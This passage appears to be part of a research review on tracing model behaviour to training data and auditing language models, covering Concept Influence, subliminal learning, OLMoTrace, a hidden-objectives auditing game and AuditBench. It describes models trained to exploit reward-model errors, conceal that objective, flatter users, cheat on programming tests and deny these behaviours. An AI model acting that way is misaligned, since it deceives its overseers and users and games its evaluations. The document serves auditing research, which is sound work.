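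Concept Influence traces one internal feature instead. The feature is a direction v in the activations of one layer, and its strength on an input x is f_v(x), the product of v and the activations. The method puts the gradient of this strength where the influence formula has the gradient of the query's loss:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, which control how menacing its answers are and how much legal vocabulary they contain. The gradient for the revenge answer is (1, 3), because most of its words are legal ones. A violent rant in the training data has a gradient of (2, 0), and a tax guide has (0, 1). Ignoring curvature, the tax guide ranks first with a score of 3, and the rant scores 2. If the feature is menace alone, its gradient is (1, 0), so the rant still scores 2 but the tax guide scores 0.

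In the real example, Concept Influence identified influential training data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. Kowal and colleagues found these topics by grouping the training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activated. The result combines example-based and feature-based explanations, since it includes a set of influential examples and a label for what they have in common.

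The researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in other areas too. Half of each of the four datasets was harmless, and the other half contained one kind of bad example: bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or wrong mathematics. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" feature, retrained the model either without the top-ranked examples or on only those, and had a language model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence separated harmful examples from harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on just the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset.

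Kowal and colleagues also derived a much simpler approximation called Vector Filter. It scores each training example by how strongly it activates the feature, without using gradients. This produces the same kind of list that researchers use to label internal features. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, compared with 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions.

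Vector Filter did best on a real collection of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning a model on all of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on just the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. Vector Filter did badly on the mathematics data, where it sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. A wrong calculation doesn't look evil, so it may barely activate the feature even if training on it makes the model worse.

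These results show that the method is useful for choosing data. It is less clear whether the method helps people understand a model, because no one tested the explanations on readers. The user also has to name the concept in advance. The feature and the rating both measured evil in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method can find a trait that nobody suspects.

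### Traits that no reader can see

In subliminal learning, a person can read the right training examples and still not see what the model learned. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A researcher tells one model that it is obsessed with cats and has it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A second model then trains on these numbers, which contain no references to cats. When asked about its favorite animal, the second model sometimes answers "cat" and may write like a cat lover. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small open model.

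The effect has limits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions a study in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) differed between training and testing. As its title suggests, the paper on LoRA ties the effect to a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added parameters. But OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so that explanation is hard to check on the GPT models.

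Attribution methods don't depend on what a text means, so they might still find the numbers responsible. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three gradient-based methods on three models. The methods identified the responsible data in some settings, but not reliably.

Even a perfect method for finding influential examples would leave the reader with a list of numbers. A developer could delete them to remove the trait, which is valuable, but nobody could look at "845, 778, 982" and predict that the model will praise cats. Exemplar theory would predict this difficulty, because people see no similarity between a row of numbers and a question about pets. The explanation would also need to name the trait. An internal feature might provide that name, but only if someone already knew to look for cats or had a good label for the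 feature that had changed.

### What developers say they want

Most research on training-data attribution began with the mathematics rather than with users. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) consulted potential users in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment, none of whom had heard of training-data attribution, and then surveyed 31 model developers.

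The developers were more interested than the end users, since faulty data causes many of the errors they have to fix. A doctor was curious about similar training cases but said there was no time to look at explanations. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on the same interviews, describes a developer who doubted that any single example could be informative in a large dataset and wanted to know about collections of data instead.

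The survey showed developers a misclassified bird and a wrong credit decision, along with a tool that listed relevant training examples. They could choose to see one to ten examples. They chose ten in 64% of cases, and nobody chose one or two. Some might have wanted more than ten, but others said that a group should stay small enough to examine. They also wanted reliable scores and some assurance that fixing one error wouldn't change the rest of the model's behavior.

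Developers had no clear favorite among three ways of defining an influential example. They chose the effect of giving an example more weight in 39% of cases, removing it in 38% and changing its label in 23%. Their choice usually depended on what they thought had caused the error. For example, someone who thought the data lacked variety wanted to add examples, while someone who suspected a wrong label wanted to correct it.

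A tool that adapts to people's hunches is pleasant to use but could easily confirm a wrong hunch. If several attribution methods disagree, a developer can keep switching between them until the examples fit the hunch. Some participants did try every setting, but they did it to submit the one with the largest gain in performance. The survey recorded what developers preferred but not whether they found the cause of the error.

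### Do they improve people's predictions?

No experiment seems to have shown people the influential training examples behind a language model's answers and then asked them to predict its answers to new questions. The closest study is *DIVINE* (2021), which used points on a chart instead of text. A simple model divided the chart into two classes with a straight line. People saw 5 or 10 training points and drew where they thought the line was. The table shows how closely the direction of their line matched that of the model's line, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means the lines are at right angles.

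| Points shown | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Influential and varied (DIVINE) | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Most influential | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The most influential points were barely better than random ones, a small difference compared with the spread of about 0.7 to 0.9 in both groups. Varied points worked far better. This fits with developers wanting groups of examples and with MMD-critic's penalty for similar prototypes. But a straight line on a chart is about the easiest model to draw from a few points, and there is no comparable chart of a language model's training examples.

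In *ProtoTEx* (2022), people saw five training examples and predicted a text classifier's decision on a five-point scale. They were right 50% of the time when the examples came from the prototypes the classifier had used and 43.3% of the time when the examples were random. Guessing would have been right 40% of the time. Because the prototype examples were not chosen by their influence on training, this small gain is only weak evidence about influential examples. Adebayo and colleagues did show people the most influential training images, but asked them whether they would recommend the model, not what it would predict.

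## What can auditors learn from examples and features when the training corpus is vast?

Someone who reads 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 36 million tokens, so a corpus of 4 trillion tokens would take about 111,000 person-years to read. A random sample is short enough to read but unlikely to include anything rare. If one document in a million is of the kind that matters, a sample of 1,000 documents has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 3 million documents, which would take roughly 120 person-years to read at 1,460 tokens each.

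Auditors, who examine a model for unwanted behavior, can read only a tiny part of the training data, so what they learn depends on how they select that part. They can use influence functions to select documents, but running these on a whole corpus takes a lot of compute. Searching for text that resembles an output, or using the model's internal features to decide what to search for, takes much less.

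### Matching an answer word for word

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search system for OLMo, a family of language models with openly available training data. For one of these models, the system searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

1. Find the passages in the model's response that also appear word for word in the training data. A passage can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, and a match inside a longer match doesn't count.
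2. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keep the passages with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages into one highlight, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, the keyword search mentioned earlier, using the user's prompt and the model's response as the query.

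Multiplying token frequencies and ranking the lowest product first favors passages that are long or contain rare words. A passage of two tokens that each occur once per million tokens has a product of 10⁻¹². It ranks above a passage of four tokens that each occur once per hundred, which has a product of 10⁻⁸, because the shorter passage is less likely to match by chance.

The search is fast because an index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Comparing a passage with the middle entry rules out half the remaining positions, so about 40 comparisons are enough for a trillion positions. If the full passage isn't in the corpus, the search still finds the longest match. For example, the place for "the cat sat quietly" might be between "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat under", which shows that the longest match is "the cat sat". For responses averaging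 458 tokens, finding the passages and documents took 4.46 seconds on ordinary processors.

The documents are often only loosely related to the response. GPT-4o rated their relevance from 0 to 3, where 2 means the right topic in a slightly different context. The first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. More than a third of the first documents scored below 2. A human expert gave similar ratings to an earlier version of the system.

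Relevance also differs from influence, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition problem with a calculation that ended in 210, and the same calculation appears word for word in its training data. The match alone doesn't show whether the model memorized that line or learned to do such calculations. Giving the model similar problems with numbers that never occur together in the data would help show which.

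### What exact matching misses

Exact matching fails when a model changes a few words. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, using code fragments from a collection of 100,000 snippets. They replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, as a programmer might rename a variable, and searched for the original snippets. They compared OLMoTrace with a hybrid search that first finds 100 candidates with similar vector representations, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment. A method scores 100% if it always ranks the original first and 50% if it always ranks it second.

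| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Each changed name breaks a long match into shorter ones, which occur in many other snippets. Very short fragments rarely contain a changed name, so exact matching does better on them. The comparison may favor the hybrid search, because its scores are identical to those from a test that applied the renaming step to only half the fragments. But the hybrid score fell by only 4 points when renaming became six times as common, so this possible advantage can't explain the 45-point gap.

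Exact matching can also make a copied passage look longer than it is. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches even if the combined passage never occurs in the corpus. A reader may then think the model copied a whole sentence when its two halves come from different documents.

For ordinary text, *InfiniSearch* (2026) goes beyond exact matching and, on average, finds documents that are more relevant to OLMo's responses.

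### A hidden objective in one document out of 10,000

Auditors often don't know which output to trace. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested audit tools on a model with a known defect that they kept secret from the auditors. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and conceal that it was doing so.

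The model also began to exploit the other five errors, although none of its training examples demonstrated this. A version that had not trained on the invented documents exploited these errors much less, which is good evidence that the documents were responsible. An auditor who searched for demonstrations would have found none, because the documents only described the behaviors.

Four teams investigated the model. The first three received a sample of the training data in which about one in 10,000 pretraining documents was invented. Reading 1,000 documents at random would have given them about a 10% chance of seeing an invented one.

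| Team | Access | What led to the documents | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's weights and training data | An internal feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's weights and training data | Odd behaviors, then an internal feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Hints from the model, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Never found | More than 14 | More than 70 |

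Team 1's time probably makes auditing with internal features look faster than it is. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team. One member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, and the organizers then put that person in a separate team. Team 1's result is therefore the best individual result from a larger group.

The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 is more informative about the value of training data. Team 3 had the model's weights but used only conversations and the data. The team made the model begin its answers with a phrase about what the model should not mention, and some of the continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. A keyword search for either would have found the invented documents, but the team found them slightly earlier by searching for a fictional person's name that happened to recur in them.

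Team 4 never identified the objective and found less than 15% of the behaviors. It could not rule out that someone had trained the model directly on each odd behavior. With access to the fine-tuning data, it could have ruled this out in many cases, because the data contained no demonstrations of some of the behaviors. The teams also differed in size and background, so the lack of data may not be the only reason Team 4 failed.

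### What the features added to a search

Team 1 found its feature by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspecting almost 200 of the features that became active. After the game, Marks and colleagues used a small separate model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. An auditor could therefore have found the documents with little compute and without using the audited model.

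Features were more useful when the behavior and the documents had little in common. A search that started from a demonstration, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, usually failed to find documents about AI research. But some of the model's features were active on both the demonstrations and the documents. When the model answered a question about wedding rings and needlessly added the atomic number of gold, one such feature ranked 18th out of a million. The training texts that activated this feature most strongly were the documents about reward models, which shared almost no words with the answer.

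An auditor who finds such a feature may still not understand it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. It also found a feature that was active both when the model exploited the supposed errors and when it read the documents. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who relied on examples from the original model might have dismissed it as a chemistry feature. The replication did not include an audit, so it doesn't show whether the feature would have helped.

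The game was also easier than a real audit, because the training data stated the cause of the behavior outright. Marks and colleagues doubt that keyword searches would be useful with real pretraining data. In a real model, an objective might develop from many sources without any document describing it.

### Putting activations into words

Auditors normally have to read many examples to work out what an internal feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, try to avoid this step. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the audited one. The first turns the list of activations at one token into a short text, and the second tries to recover the activations from that text. Training reduces the average error

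$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

where h is the original list of activations, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both models on summaries of ordinary text and then discouraging the first model from moving too far from that style. The descriptions still contain many invented details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions are right about general themes around 64% of the time but about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. Claims that recur at several neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading, and claims about its reasoning are much harder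 to check.

The descriptions also give auditors more to read. Each one can be about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens. At 300 tokens a minute, a person would need about 278 hours to read them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on the model from the 2025 game, with an AI agent as the auditor. Agents with the descriptions but no training data identified the hidden objective in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations. The autoencoder's own training data did not include the invented documents, so the descriptions must have drawn on what the audited model had learned. The result depended on which layer the agents examined, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual behaviors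 but not reward models.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

Results from one model may not apply to others, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country. Half learned from conversations that demonstrated the behavior, and half from documents that described it. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behavior, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

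| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts, continued as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts, with the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts, with the start of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write prompts, then show the agent those prompts with the audited model's responses. This gives the agent many varied examples of the audited model's behavior. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it succeeded no more often than it did with ordinary conversation.

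Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they helped in some cases. With one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts without features and 8 of 16 with them. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. But with two of the tools that provided varied examples, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

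Agents often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

How a model was trained also affected the results. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The model in the 2025 game had learned about reward models from documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds to audit. AuditBench did not let agents search the training data, so it can't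 show how much such a search would have helped.

### Proposing a hypothesis and trying to break it

These audits suggest that features are useful for forming a hypothesis when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. The auditor can then use examples to test the hypothesis and find where it stops applying. The most informative examples are those that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. It still answered one question in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the mention of vodka was not the reason. The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English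 with answers left in the original language, and they found such data. This finding makes the explanation plausible, but retraining the model without those examples would test it directly.

The 2025 game shows how a counterexample can separate two hypotheses. Suppose an auditor notices that a model adds chocolate to recipes. The model may have learned only this habit, or it may do whatever it has learned that reward models prefer. More examples of chocolate in recipes would fit both hypotheses. Marks and colleagues therefore gave the model news articles, one of which described a new error in reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary blocks of code, and asked about a different article. The model often adopted the new behavior, and did so more often than when the article described similar preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. An auditor who thought the model had learned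 only a list of habits would not have predicted this.

Examples can also show the limits of a behavior. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated other people normally. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model responded to people from different AI companies and found the favoritism. Examples also suggested the hypothesis, since none of the tools for examining activations helped.

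| Step | Useful evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a hypothesis | Internal features or descriptions of activations | Shown in some audits, but varied examples of behavior did better in AuditBench |
| Trace it to training data | Documents that match the hypothesis | Shown when documents stated the cause outright. Inferred for other kinds of data |
| Find where it applies | Similar cases that differ in one respect | Shown with AI agents. Inferred for people |
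| Try to break it | Cases in which rival hypotheses predict different outputs | Shown by researchers who knew the answer. Inferred for auditors who don't |

None of these studies compared auditors who used this sequence with auditors who used only features or only examples. The argument for combining features and examples is based on what each contributed in separate investigations.

### Behavior that comes from many weak examples

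A short list of training examples explains little if thousands or millions of documents each contributed slightly to a behavior. Suppose a million documents contributed equally. The top ten would account for 0.001% of the effect, and deleting them would make no measurable difference. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, question the common assumption that a small set of examples is responsible for a behavior. They instead measure how densely the training data covers the area around a query q:

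$$D(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x_i,q)$$

Here K is the similarity between the query and training example xᵢ. The exemplar model of human categorization uses the same kind of sum.

The researchers added paraphrases of 1,000 test questions to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's accuracy on those questions rose with the number of paraphrases, and the density measure predicted the improvement. The results were weaker for a pretraining corpus of about 3.5 billion passages. A model predicted a text slightly better when the text's nearest neighbors in the corpus were closer, but the relationship reversed when the researchers measured density with randomly chosen passages. Density may show that a topic has a lot of support in the data, but it doesn't show what the supporting documents have in common.

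Internal features can summarize a vast training corpus. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) represents each document by the features it activates. An auditor can then look for features that are more common in one collection than in another, or that occur together unexpectedly. In one application, the method found trigger phrases that the language model Tulu-3 had learned from its training data. The method was also cheaper and more reliable than having language models read the documents.

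A summary of how often features are active in a dataset gives the auditor a pattern instead of a list of documents. If a feature for flattery were active in 3% of one fine-tuning dataset and 0.5% of another, an auditor could retrain a small model with fewer flattering examples. But the summary can contain only what the features represent, so it would probably miss traits like those in subliminal learning, where the responsible examples are just rows of numbers.

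### Who can see the training data?

Most of these methods require access that outside auditors rarely have. OLMo's training data is public, but the training data for many other models is proprietary. Marks and colleagues allowed Team 4 only to converse with the model because they thought auditors outside a lab would have this level of access.

Outside auditors may not need a copy of the corpus, because a developer could run OLMoTrace or a similar search on its own computers and return only the matching passages. Even short passages can reveal personal information or copyrighted text, however, and none of these studies tested such an arrangement. It would probably work best if auditors could choose their own queries and learn how many documents matched. A few documents chosen by the developer could show that the corpus contains a certain kind of text, but couldn't rule out other kinds.

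Access to the model's activations would also help, since the descriptions sometimes revealed the hidden objective without any training data. But they did so only 12% to 15% of the time, which makes them a poor substitute for the data. In the same experiment, agents that could search the pretraining data often found the invented documents almost immediately.

### Agents that read in place of people

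AI agents can read far more than people, but even if they read everything, they still have to pick out the relevant documents. Suppose an agent checks all 3.2 billion documents in OLMo's training data for a kind of text that occurs in one document per million, or about 3,200 in total. If the agent recognizes every one but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it produces about 3.2 million false alarms, so only about one flagged document in a thousand is the kind it was looking for.

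Agents can also search in the wrong place. In the test of natural language autoencoders, agents with only the pretraining data did better than agents that also had the fine-tuning data. The agents with both datasets seemed to assume that the problem came from fine-tuning, so they mostly searched there and missed the documents in the pretraining data. Activation descriptions helped the agents with both datasets but not those with only the pretraining data. Investigating each part of the training data separately might prevent this mistake.

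An agent's success also doesn't show that a person would understand the model. The agents in these tests submitted written reports, which another language model graded. Nobody tested whether someone who read a report could then predict the audited model's behavior in new cases. A forward simulation test could measure this by having one group read only the agent's conclusion and another group also see the examples and failed counterexamples behind it.
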